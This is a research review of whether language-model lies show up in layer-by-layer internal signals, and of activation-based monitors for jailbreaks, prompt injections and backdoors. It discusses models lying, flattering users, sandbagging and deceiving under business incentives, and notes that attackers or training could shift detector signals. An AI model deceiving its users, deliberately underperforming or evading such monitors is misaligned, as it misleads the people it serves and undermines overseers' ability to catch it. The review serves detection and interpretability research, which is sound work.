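People usually take longer to answer when they lie. The usual explanation, summarised in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026), is what psychologists call cognitive load. A liar has to recall the truth, hold it back and find something else to say, while an honest speaker only has to recall it.

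If a model first arrives at the true answer and then replaces it, the false answer should settle in a later layer than a true one would. It wouldn't take more time per token, because an ordinary transformer runs the same layers for every token.

Most relevant studies count a false answer as a lie if the same model gives the true answer when asked for it. This definition separates lies from ignorance without requiring evidence of intent. It also covers cases that people might not call lies, such as agreeing with a user's mistake.

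### The first direct test

Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, appear to have been the first to test the idea with intermediate readouts. They gave zephyr-7b-beta, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, unfinished factual statements with an instruction to lie or to tell the truth. They kept only the statements the model completed truthfully under one instruction and falsely under the other. Then they applied the logit lens at the last token before the answer, such as the "is" before "Paris" or "Rome".

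True answers settled earlier than false ones. The probability of the token the model finally chose rose at an earlier layer and reached a higher value. The readout was also less spread out from the middle layers onwards. Its KL divergence from the final prediction started higher for true answers but dropped earlier and faster. The pattern was similar in Llama chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, with the tuned lens, and with other wordings of the instructions.

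The effect was stronger for statements about cities and much weaker for a set of trivia statements, where the model more often failed to give the true answer. Dombrowski and Corlouer compared medians and quartiles and did no statistical tests.

### More ways to be wrong than right

Dombrowski and Corlouer suspect that most of their effect is unrelated to dishonesty. A question about a capital city has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model told to lie can divide its probability among the wrong ones. If it spreads its probability evenly over $n$ answers, the entropy is $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 4.3 bits for 20 false cities and 0 bits for one true city.

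Having several almost equally good wrong answers can delay settling, even if very early layers determine that the model will lie. Suppose "Paris" leads its nearest rival by 5 logits when the model tells the truth, while "Rome" leads "Madrid" by only 0.1 when it lies. A late layer that adds 0.2 to the runner-up's logit changes the top answer only when the model lies, so the lie settles later.

The spread of the final prediction can also explain why the divergence started higher for true answers. If an early readout is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, its divergence from the final prediction is $\log_2 32{,}000$ minus the final entropy. That gives 15.0 bits when the final prediction is certain of the true city and 10.6 bits when it is spread evenly over the 20 false ones.

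But the final spread alone doesn't explain why the divergence dropped earlier for true answers. If both readouts approached their final form at the same rate, the curve for true answers would fall more steeply, but both curves would reach zero at the same layer. When the model lied, the late layers must still have been changing the readout, perhaps only by shifting the balance among the wrong answers. Having the model honestly answer a question with many right answers, such as a request to name any city in France, would show whether choosing among candidates causes the same delay.

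In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give an example of this kind of competition in Llama 3.1 8B. They told the model to lie about the capital of Australia and read its states at several tokens before the answer. At the question mark, late layers favoured "Canberra", with an entropy of about 2. At a formatting token that introduces the reply, the candidates included New York, Sydney and Perth, and the entropy was about 6. The model finally answered "Melbourne".

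### True-or-false questions

A true-or-false question removes this problem, because it has exactly one wrong answer. The entropy can't exceed 1 bit whether the model lies or not.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) used such questions with honest, neutral and deceptive prompts. They trained probes at each layer to predict the answer that the prompt called for. Under all three prompts, accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and near layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, which at first sight suggests that false answers settle as early as true ones.

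However, the probes may have been detecting only whether the statement was true. Under the deceptive prompt, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe trained on those prompts can use the direction for truth with its sign reversed, and it will score as well as a probe trained on honest prompts. This could happen even at a layer where the instruction to lie has had no effect.

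The models also didn't always give the required answer. When told to lie about negated statements, Llama still answered truthfully 32% of the time and Gemma 44%. Long and colleagues conclude that the models preserve the truth and that later layers change the answer they give. If so, lies might settle later than true answers, but the probes can't show whether they do.

They also compared the models' internal features under the different prompts. In Llama, the deceptive prompt changed the features most sharply between about layers 10 and 16, while the honest and neutral prompts gave similar features throughout. This is better evidence about where the instruction takes effect, although they didn't intervene to test whether these changes cause the lie.

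In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) instructed Llama-2-70b-chat to lie on true-or-false questions. Probing, patching and erasing information all identified the same five layers as important. Changing only 46 attention heads, under 1% of the total, was enough to affect the lying. These results locate part of the mechanism but don't show at which layer the final answer settles.

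### From the truth to its opposite

In a true-or-false task, researchers can also follow the direction that separates a model's states for true statements from its states for false ones. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, measured this direction under honest and lying instructions. In the earlier layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were nearly parallel. They diverged from about layer 9 and were nearly opposite in the late layers. Yang and colleagues interpret this as the model first retrieving the fact and then transforming it to follow the instruction.

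The experiment's design almost guarantees how this rotation ends. A true statement has to produce "True" under one instruction and "False" under the other, and the researchers excluded trials where the model didn't follow the instruction. The late states at the answer position therefore have to separate true statements from false ones in opposite directions under the two instructions. The parallel directions at the start are more informative, because they suggest that the model represents the truth in much the same way whether it is about to lie or answer truthfully.

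An earlier forum study described a similar process in chat models of different sizes, including some with about 70 billion parameters. In Llama 2 7B, the states under honest and lying instructions separated at around layer 8. True and false statements separated at around layer 13, and the true-false directions under the two instructions became opposite by around layer 19. The larger models went through all three stages. A Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters never lied when told to, and its two directions stayed nearly parallel to the last layer. This doesn't show that the rotation causes lying, because the directions would be expected to stay parallel in a model that gives the same answers under both instructions.

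Yang and colleagues tested causation by copying the outputs of attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. Copying a handful of heads in the middle layers shifted the answer towards the lie and also produced the rotation, while copying the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the lie and the rotation have a common cause, rather than one causing the other.

The same rotation appeared in a task that involves no dishonesty, where the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's point of view. If turning one answer into another takes extra layers, a change of perspective should also need them.

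When Yang and colleagues told the model to lie but it answered truthfully, its states still resembled those of successful lies along one of the directions they measured, so the instruction itself has an effect. Any comparison between a lying prompt and an honest one includes that effect. This applies to the 2024 experiment too, since its true and false answers came from different prompts.

### Lies that form before the answer

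Huan and colleagues looked for the layers that Llama 3.1 8B needs in order to lie. They asked for one-word answers, so each question had many possible lies. In their main interventions, they zeroed the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply.

Doing this in roughly the first 15 of the 32 layers made the model lie much less and often tell the truth instead. The same intervention had little effect when the model was supposed to be honest. Blocking attention showed that the formatting tokens took in the subject of the question at around layer 10 and the instruction to lie at around layers 11 and 12. The last token then collected the result at around layer 13. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the important layers were later, from about 13 to 23.

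Huan and colleagues conclude that these tokens serve as a scratchpad specifically for lying. But a lie depends on the instruction to lie as well as the question, so damage that stops the model from using the instruction would leave it giving its ordinary, true answer. To show that the scratchpad is specific to lying, they would have to test the same damage with other instructions that change the answer, such as a request to reply in French.

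Much of the model's work happens before the last token. A lie could therefore take more computation than a truth and still settle no later, because the model could do the extra work at earlier positions. Applying the lens only at the token just before the answer could easily miss this work.

### When the user names the wrong answer

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong, comes closest to a test without the entropy problem. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses four-option science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user said, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". The wrong answers meet the definition of a lie used here, and the model doesn't have to choose among several wrong options because the user has named one.

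One study applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B and compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters. Up to layer 16, every letter stayed near 25%. After that layer, the right answer's probability rose sharply when the user gave no opinion, and the wrong answer's rose sharply when the user had endorsed it. The false answers showed no obvious delay relative to the true ones.

Activation patching showed a difference that the lens did not. Chen, Ying and colleagues copied the last token's state from the run without an opinion into the run with one. This began to restore the right answer at about layer 12, so the user's opinion had reached the last token by then. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options, which also changes the model's answer but involves no opinion. Patching then had almost no effect before layer 17.

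The false answer therefore did involve different processing, but that processing happened before the lens could read any answer. The opinion seems to redirect the search for an answer, so the model may not retrieve the true answer at the last token and then replace it. The results on instructed lying in the same model point to similar layers. The rotation starts at around layer 9, and the interventions on lying have the most effect up to about layer 15. If the lie is mostly determined before the lens can read an answer, false and true answers may settle at the same depth.

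This evidence has some limits. The curves are averages over questions, and Chen, Ying and colleagues didn't calculate a settling depth for each answer. Restricting the readout to four letters also hides any competition from other tokens. Repeating an answer the user supplied may also be easier than inventing a lie.

Sycophancy and instructed lying involve some of the same attention heads. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranks heads by how strongly they write to the residual stream in each task. In seven models, the rank correlations between the tasks were 0.73 to 0.93. The top-ranked heads overlapped less. The two tasks shared 25 of the top 34 heads in Qwen3-8B, but only 7 of the top 26 in Gemma-2-9B.

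The wording of a prompt can also shift the layer at which a false answer appears. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) reports tests of a model under pressure from a panel's wrong answer. A gap in the readout of the four answer letters first appeared at layer 14 or 16 when the panel's answer arrived as tool output, and at layer 17 when it arrived as an assistant message. The model gave in at least 97% of the time in all three cases. A three-layer difference between false and true answers would therefore mean little if the prompts for the two were worded differently.

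### Late changes that aren't specific to lying

In *Overthinking the Truth*, some false answers replaced true ones in late layers when the worked examples in the prompt had wrong labels, though the prompts contained no instruction to lie. The tasks had fixed sets of labels, so an unlimited number of possible wrong answers can't explain the late change.

Suppressing a word can change a model's prediction in late layers even when the answer isn't false. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a 28-layer model told not to use a particular word. The word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21, then started to rise. It peaked around layer 25 and fell again when the model obeyed, but kept rising when the model disobeyed. A lie that requires the model to avoid the true word could look similar. Late settling would then indicate suppression, which also occurs when a model follows a harmless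 instruction.

### Effort in written tokens

A model that reasons in writing can spend more effort on a lie by writing more before it answers. Morales and colleagues gave three reasoning models 210 four-option multiple-choice questions and had them answer as a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who doesn't care what is true. The table shows how much less the models wrote as truth-tellers than in the other two roles.

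| Model | Reasoning tokens compared with lying | Reasoning tokens compared with indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% fewer | 9.4% fewer |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% fewer | 51.8% fewer |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% fewer | 75.3% fewer |

The Gemma figures cover only answers with some written reasoning. Gemma wrote no reasoning on 28.4% of questions as a truth-teller and 5.8% as a liar, so the full difference is larger than the one in the table.

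The results fit the cognitive-load hypothesis for lying, but the indifferent role is a problem for it. Morales and colleagues expected that role to take the least effort because it doesn't require keeping track of the truth. It took about as much effort as lying in two models and more in Qwen. In that role, GPT-OSS-120B chose the right answer 76% of the time but wrote about twice as much as it did as a truth-teller. Much of the extra length must therefore come from something other than producing falsehoods.

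The written reasoning suggests several causes. It sometimes covered what the model's role required, whether the answer fitted that role, or whether the prompt was a test of the model's safety training. In the liar role, models also had to choose among three wrong options, and they sometimes ranked these by how convincing they were. The problem of having more wrong answers than right ones therefore affects written reasoning too.

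Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models dilemmas in which being honest could mean losing something, such as a raise if they credited a colleague's work. The models were free to recommend either the honest or the deceptive option. They were more likely to recommend honesty if they reasoned first, and generally more so the longer they reasoned. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

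This is consistent with instructed liars reasoning longer, because they had no choice about whether to lie. But it means that long reasoning alone is a poor sign of dishonesty.

Yuan and colleagues also measured something like settling depth along the written reasoning, by stopping the models after each sentence and making them choose. Among cases where reasoning had changed the model's initial choice, those that ended in honesty reached their final answer sooner than those that ended in deception. The models had only two options, so the number of possible lies can't explain the difference. Deceptive choices also changed more often when the researchers reworded the dilemma, sampled the reasoning again or added noise to the activations. The slower settling may therefore reflect a general tendency to return to honesty rather than the effort of constructing a lie. The experiment also tested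 whether models would recommend deception, which didn't require them to state anything false themselves.

### Lies from training and lies for a goal

Settling depth has been measured directly only for instructed lies, in the 2024 study's sentence completions. Models fine-tuned to answer falsely may work differently. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that such training might teach a model a simple reflex instead of a deceptive strategy. A model that has learned to give wrong answers directly would have no true answer to replace, so its false answers might settle as early as true ones.

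Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on right answers and another on wrong ones. In four of the five, a probe could tell the copies apart almost perfectly within the first three layers. This doesn't show that answers settle early, because fine-tuning left a strong trace from the first layer whatever the training data contained, and the probe dropped to near chance when the questions were reworded. Zolfaghari doesn't claim that the models retained the right answers.

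Models that deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, also show evidence of separate steps. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, produced this behaviour in three models by prompting and by several kinds of training. In their account, early layers encode the intention to underperform, and the answer becomes fixed at a later layer. Resetting a single direction at one layer between these two points restored the model's full ability. This failed at every layer for one training method, which had changed the whole state across many layers. The order of these steps matches the sycophancy results, but the experiment doesn't compare when right and wrong answers settle.

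Lies told for a goal are the most relevant to safety, but no published study appears to have measured their settling depth. Yang and colleagues come closest: they gave models roles such as a salesperson who wants to close a sale, without telling them to lie, and found the same rotation between the directions for truth. They also trained a classifier on the path of the model's states through the layers to distinguish three kinds of answer: honest answers under an honest prompt, honest answers in the role, and deceptive answers in the role. It was right 82% of the time, or 68% when they trained it on instructed lies instead, compared with 33% by chance. This suggests that the two kinds of lie share some of their processing but not all of it.

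Researchers could use existing models to measure settling depth on lies told without instruction. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes customer-service tests in which agents have a business incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied in most areas of service, while Llama 3.1 8B lied in many of them. Llama's weights are public, and researchers have already traced instructed lying and sycophancy in this model.

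To test whether lies settle later than truths, researchers would have to match the two for difficulty. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on logic puzzles that gave them no incentive to deceive. They looked for cases where a model got a puzzle wrong but correctly answered a simpler question about the same facts. For most models, this inconsistency increased as the puzzles got harder. Wu and colleagues treat it as a sign of deception when it comes with a consistent bias towards one kind of answer, but the model may just have failed at the harder puzzle. If such answers settled late, the puzzle's difficulty could be the cause, rather than deception.

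## Using layer-by-layer signals to flag unusual behaviour

A monitor could learn what a model's processing normally looks like at each layer and flag any input whose processing departs from that pattern, whatever the cause. This approach may not require knowing whether the model's predictions settle in later layers when it lies.

Interest in monitors that read activations is growing because they don't depend on a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable as evidence. According to AISI, one frontier model usually monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

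### From a path to an alarm

To build a detector for unusual behaviour, researchers run the model on ordinary inputs, record one or more numbers at every layer, and learn the normal range of those numbers across the layers. They then score each new input by how far its numbers depart from that range. If 5% of ordinary inputs score above the alarm threshold, the detector should raise false alarms on about 5% of similar inputs in use.

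Some layer-by-layer signals measure depth use, such as the distance between an intermediate layer's prediction and the final one. Others describe the content of the activations, such as which other prompts produce similar activations. A detector trained on content signals from cooking questions alone may flag questions about law, even if the model's predictions settle at the same layers for both.

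"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" (2023) tested layer-by-layer predictions as a way to detect prompt injection, an attack in which text slipped into a model's input tells it to abandon its task. Pythia-12B was given nine sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. The log-probability of every answer option was recorded at each layer. Two standard outlier detectors then learned how these values normally change across layers, using only clean prompts.

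On five of the nine tasks, these detectors reached an AUROC of at least 0.98. But a simpler method, which measured how far the state in one middle layer was from normal, scored 1.00 on all five and on a sixth task, where the better path detector reached 0.74. A path detector clearly beat it on only one task, scoring 0.81 against 0.57.

The injection also cut the model's score to nearly zero on four of the five easy tasks. A change that large might be detectable from the final prediction alone, but the comparison didn't include a detector that used only the last layer.

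### Distances from normal activations

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) monitor what each layer adds to the residual stream. They take the update $u_l$ at the last token of the prompt and compare it with the updates for 200 ordinary prompts. An ordinary distance would depend mostly on the components that vary most, so they divide each component's deviation by its usual spread:

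$$s_l = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{u_{l,i} - \mu_{l,i}}{\sigma_{l,i}}\right)^2}$$

Here $\mu_{l,i}$ and $\sigma_{l,i}$ are the mean and standard deviation of component $i$ over the ordinary prompts. Suppose an update has two components, the first with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, the second with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. An update of (7, 1.4) is one standard deviation from the mean in the first component and four in the second, so $s_l = \sqrt{1 + 16} \approx 4.1$. Nearly all of this score comes from the second component, although it differs from its mean by only 0.4.

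The next step combines the layers. For each layer, $z_l$ is the number of standard deviations by which $s_l$ differs from its own average. The overall score is

$$D = \sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z},$$

where $\Sigma$ records how the layers' scores normally vary together. This is called the Mahalanobis distance, and $s_l$ is a simplified version that ignores correlations. If two layers normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9, then scores of +2 at both give $D \approx 2.1$. Scores of +2 and −2 give $D \approx 8.9$, because that combination is very rare. Two hundred prompts are too few to estimate all these correlations well, so Min and colleagues use a standard correction that pulls them towards zero.

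They tested three threats (backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections) on four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They set the threshold to flag 10% of harmless inputs, but the actual rates were higher. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

| Input | Flagged | Harmless inputs flagged |
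|---|---|---|
| Backdoor triggers, average per model | 95.8–99.3% | 12.5–15.7% |
| Jailbreaks from a well-known role-play template | 92–100% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreaks with machine-optimised strings | 65.5–99% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreaks with softer role-play | 62–100% | 13–22% |
| Instructions hidden in emails or coding questions | 100% | 13–19% |
| Malicious code hidden in coding questions | 43–100% | 13–19% |

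The backdoor averages leave out two of the 56 backdoored models, which misbehaved even without the trigger. With those two included, the average falls to 90.6% for Llama 3 8B and 93.2% for Qwen2.5-14B.

This detector is of the content kind because any unusual update raises the score, whether or not the model relies on more layers. Min and colleagues also tried 16 signals for spotting backdoors in Llama 3, including KL divergence and a token's rank in the logit lens, which come closer to measuring settling. On average, the unusual-update score was best at separating triggered prompts from clean ones.

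The jailbreak signal was strongest in layers 0 to 5, which Min and colleagues attribute to unusual token patterns. A simple check for odd-looking text might catch many of the same prompts, but their baselines didn't include one. They compared the method with LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled examples of each attack. LLMScan's average AUROC was 0.16 higher on Llama 3 and 0.03 higher on Qwen2.5-14B. But LLMScan needs 65 to 113 forward passes per prompt, and it can't be trained for an attack nobody has labelled.

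### Which prompts a state resembles

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, use only the order of the distances. Their reference bank contains 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer, they rank all 1,600 by how close their last-token states are to the new prompt's, and record the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones.

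For a typical harmless prompt, these ranks should stay low throughout. A jailbreak may look more like a harmful request in the middle of the network and more like a harmless one later. In the attack that Zhang and colleagues plotted, prompts were closest to the harmful references at around layers 16 to 20 and moved towards the harmless ones after about layer 22. An isolation forest trained only on harmless paths then flags unusual ones. It repeatedly splits the data at random, and an unusual path ends up on its own after fewer splits than a typical one.

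The method's AUROC, averaged over ten kinds of jailbreak, ranged from 0.923 to 0.953 across four models. The method beat all seven rival detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. One rival, a classifier that uses only the last layer's states, had averages from 0.631 to 0.808.

A separate test on Llama 2 7B added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. The table compares four of the detectors.

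| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of harmless neighbours at every layer | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| Classifier on last-layer states | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| Second language model as judge | 99% | 4% | 55% |
| Comparing responses to altered copies of the prompt | 95% | 6% | 4% |

A quarter of the harmless reference prompts were look-alikes from the same benchmark as the test prompts, which probably helped. When the last-layer classifier also trained on look-alikes, it still flagged 27% of them and caught only 23% of the jailbreaks. So the look-alikes alone don't explain the advantage.

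The competing detectors' results vary a lot from one test to another. The method in the last row caught 95% of attacks at a 6% false-alarm rate, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.89. In the main comparison, its AUROC was 0.551 on the same model and type of attack. The two tests used different harmless prompts, so the size of any detector's advantage may depend heavily on that choice. Zhang and colleagues also left out detectors that need jailbreak examples for calibration, so their results don't show that ranks beat a probe trained on the attacks it is meant to detect.

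Ranks also describe content. Probes can already detect harmfulness by the middle layers, so it isn't surprising that neighbouring prompts show it too. Using several depths seems to help. The deeper half of the layers worked better than the shallower half, and all the layers together worked best.

### Does the shape of the path matter?

Entropy looks more like a measure of depth use, because it reflects the uncertainty of an intermediate readout. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) use the logit lens to compute it at eight evenly spaced layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 7B. But they track how it changes from one prompt token to the next within a single layer, rather than from one layer to the next.

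They compared the level of each path, such as its mean entropy, with its shape. One measure of shape is monotonicity, the share of steps between neighbouring tokens that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. Another is Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of positions:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that rise} - \text{pairs that fall}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

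If five tokens have entropies of 5, 4, 6, 3 and 2, three of the four steps go down, so monotonicity is 0.75 when down is the harmful direction. Entropy rises in two of the ten pairs and falls in eight, so $\tau = -0.6$. Reversing the order leaves the mean at 4 but lowers monotonicity to 0.25 and changes $\tau$ to +0.6.

The next table gives the AUROC for telling harmful requests from ordinary chat prompts, at a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

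| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.617 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| Monotonicity | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |

Shape clearly outperforms level in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, mean entropy, the measure of level, outperforms tau and comes close to monotonicity. The comparison also puts level at a disadvantage, because Nikolenko and colleagues found that mean entropy works best at the final layer. The table is therefore not evidence that a path in the middle of the network outperforms ordinary final-layer entropy.

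The advantage of measuring shape at middle layers also varies between models. Moving to the final layer reduced tau's average AUROC over six pairs of datasets from 0.796 to 0.458 in Gemma, but only from 0.752 to 0.743 in Qwen.

The signal failed when the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones in form. Monotonicity's average AUROC dropped to about 0.35 in Llama and Qwen and 0.44 in Gemma. An AUROC below 0.5 means that harmless prompts tend to look more suspicious than harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful.

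Prompt length could be part of the explanation, since entropy often changes as the context gets longer. The researchers list length, perplexity and probes among the baselines that still need testing. They didn't check whether any prompt got past a model's safety training. They also didn't set an alarm threshold, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with those of the other detectors.

### Spotting wrong answers

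Wrong answers are a more natural target for a measure of depth use, because a model's uncertainty might show in how its state approaches the final state. In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues come closest to testing this. For each token of an answer, they measure the cosine similarity between its state at every layer and its state after the last layer. They first tried the KL divergence between intermediate and final predictions, but its path through the layers was too irregular from one token to the next.

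They then find the layer $b$ where the similarity curve bends most sharply. A token gets a high confidence score if its similarity was steady before the bend and rose steeply after it. The second part of the score is the average rise per layer, and since the final similarity is always 1, it reduces to

$$\frac{1 - s_b}{L - b},$$

where $s_b$ is the similarity at the bend and $L$ is the number of layers. In a 32-layer model, a token that bends at layer 12 with a similarity of 0.9 gets $0.1/20 = 0.005$. A token that bends at layer 28 with a similarity of 0.4 gets $0.6/4 = 0.15$. This part of the score therefore rewards late, sudden convergence, although Bu and colleagues describe early convergence as the sign of confidence. The formula fits better with the deep-thinking ratio, where late settling went with correct answers.

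The full method told right answers from wrong ones better than several entropy-based measures in all 24 combinations of six models and four question-answering datasets. But much of its lead can come from how it combines tokens, which is to weight each one by the attention it receives when the model produces the last token. The table shows how the AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model changes when a plain average replaces those weights. Predictive entropy, in the last column, uses only output probabilities.

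| Dataset | Full method | Plain average over tokens | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| NewsQA | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| SQuAD | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Natural Questions | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

With plain averaging, the layer scores beat predictive entropy on only one of the four datasets. This is weak evidence that the path through the layers reveals more about errors than the final prediction does. The comparison also didn't include a probe.

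In *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026) compare a layer-by-layer signal with linear probes. They rescale each layer's state into positive numbers that add up to one and calculate the KL divergence between every pair of layers. They then train a classifier on the resulting grid, which has 1,024 numbers for a 32-layer model, to predict whether an answer is correct. The grid captures how much the layers differ but not what any of them represents, so it is closer to a measure of depth use than a probe on the raw state is.

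The main measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, is high when a detector ranks errors ahead of correct answers. On average, the grids scored 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points below the probes on the datasets used for training, depending on the model, and 1.0 to 2.9 points above them on other datasets. The differences between layers therefore carry almost as much information about errors as the states do, and this information transfers slightly better to new datasets. The grids' probability estimates were also more accurate than the probes', most of all for Llama 3.1 8B on new datasets. Each grid classifier still needed labelled right and wrong answers, so it wouldn't replace a detector that learns only from normal behaviour.

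### New tasks and new kinds of lie

Detectors that learn only from ordinary inputs depend heavily on which inputs are used. Min and colleagues found that calibration on general instructions didn't carry over to email or coding questions, so they recalibrated on examples from each. Their method works on several models, but each model needs its own calibration. The choice of reference prompts also mattered for the neighbour ranks. When Zhang and colleagues took the harmful references from one dataset and varied the source of the harmless ones, the AUROC ranged from 0.818 to 0.929.

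The clearest evidence on transfer between kinds of lie comes from ordinary probes. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes mainly on direct fabrications and tested them on four other kinds of lie by Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The table shows the AUROC of a simple linear probe at two depths. The last column gives a ceiling from a probe trained on half of each test set. That probe read the model's states at 66% depth during a follow-up question about whether the model had just been deceptive.

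| Kind of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model, such as that it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies 87% of the time. Reversing its output would give 0.87, but developers would need labelled lies of that kind to know to reverse it. More complex probes didn't solve the problem. Averaged over the four kinds of lie and both depths, the six types of transferred probe scored between 0.41 and 0.48. The ceiling averaged 0.93, so the information was there, but the transferred probes had learned to use it incorrectly.

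The better depth also changed from one kind of lie to another. A detector that reads every layer doesn't have to choose one, but it still has to learn which pattern indicates a lie. For example, the path classifier that Yang and colleagues built for lies told in a role was less accurate when it was trained on instructed lies. An outlier detector could avoid training on lies, but it would work only if lying made the path unusual compared with everything else the model does. Attackers who know about a detector could also shift the signal, as could training that rewards a model for avoiding the detector's alarms.

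### How many alarms would be real

Most of these studies test detectors on similar numbers of harmless and harmful inputs, but harmful inputs may be very rare in actual use. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It would raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be real.

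A 1% false-alarm rate is also lower than these detectors achieve on ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues report 5%, which would produce about 50,000 false alarms in the same million requests. Min and colleagues report 12.5 to 15.7% for backdoors, which would produce about 125,000 to 157,000, and their system would refuse to answer every falsely flagged request.

For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless request in 10,500. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in testing, researchers would need about 30,000 harmless prompts to be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate was below 0.01%. A calibration set of 200 is far too small to set a threshold that precisely. AUROC gives little guidance because it averages over all thresholds, and nearly all of them would produce far too many alarms.

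A detector that takes little compute might still be useful for choosing which requests get a slower check. If the second check also caught 95% of bad requests and flagged 1% of harmless ones, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But if both checks react to unusual wording, they will tend to flag the same harmless requests, and many more false alarms will remain.
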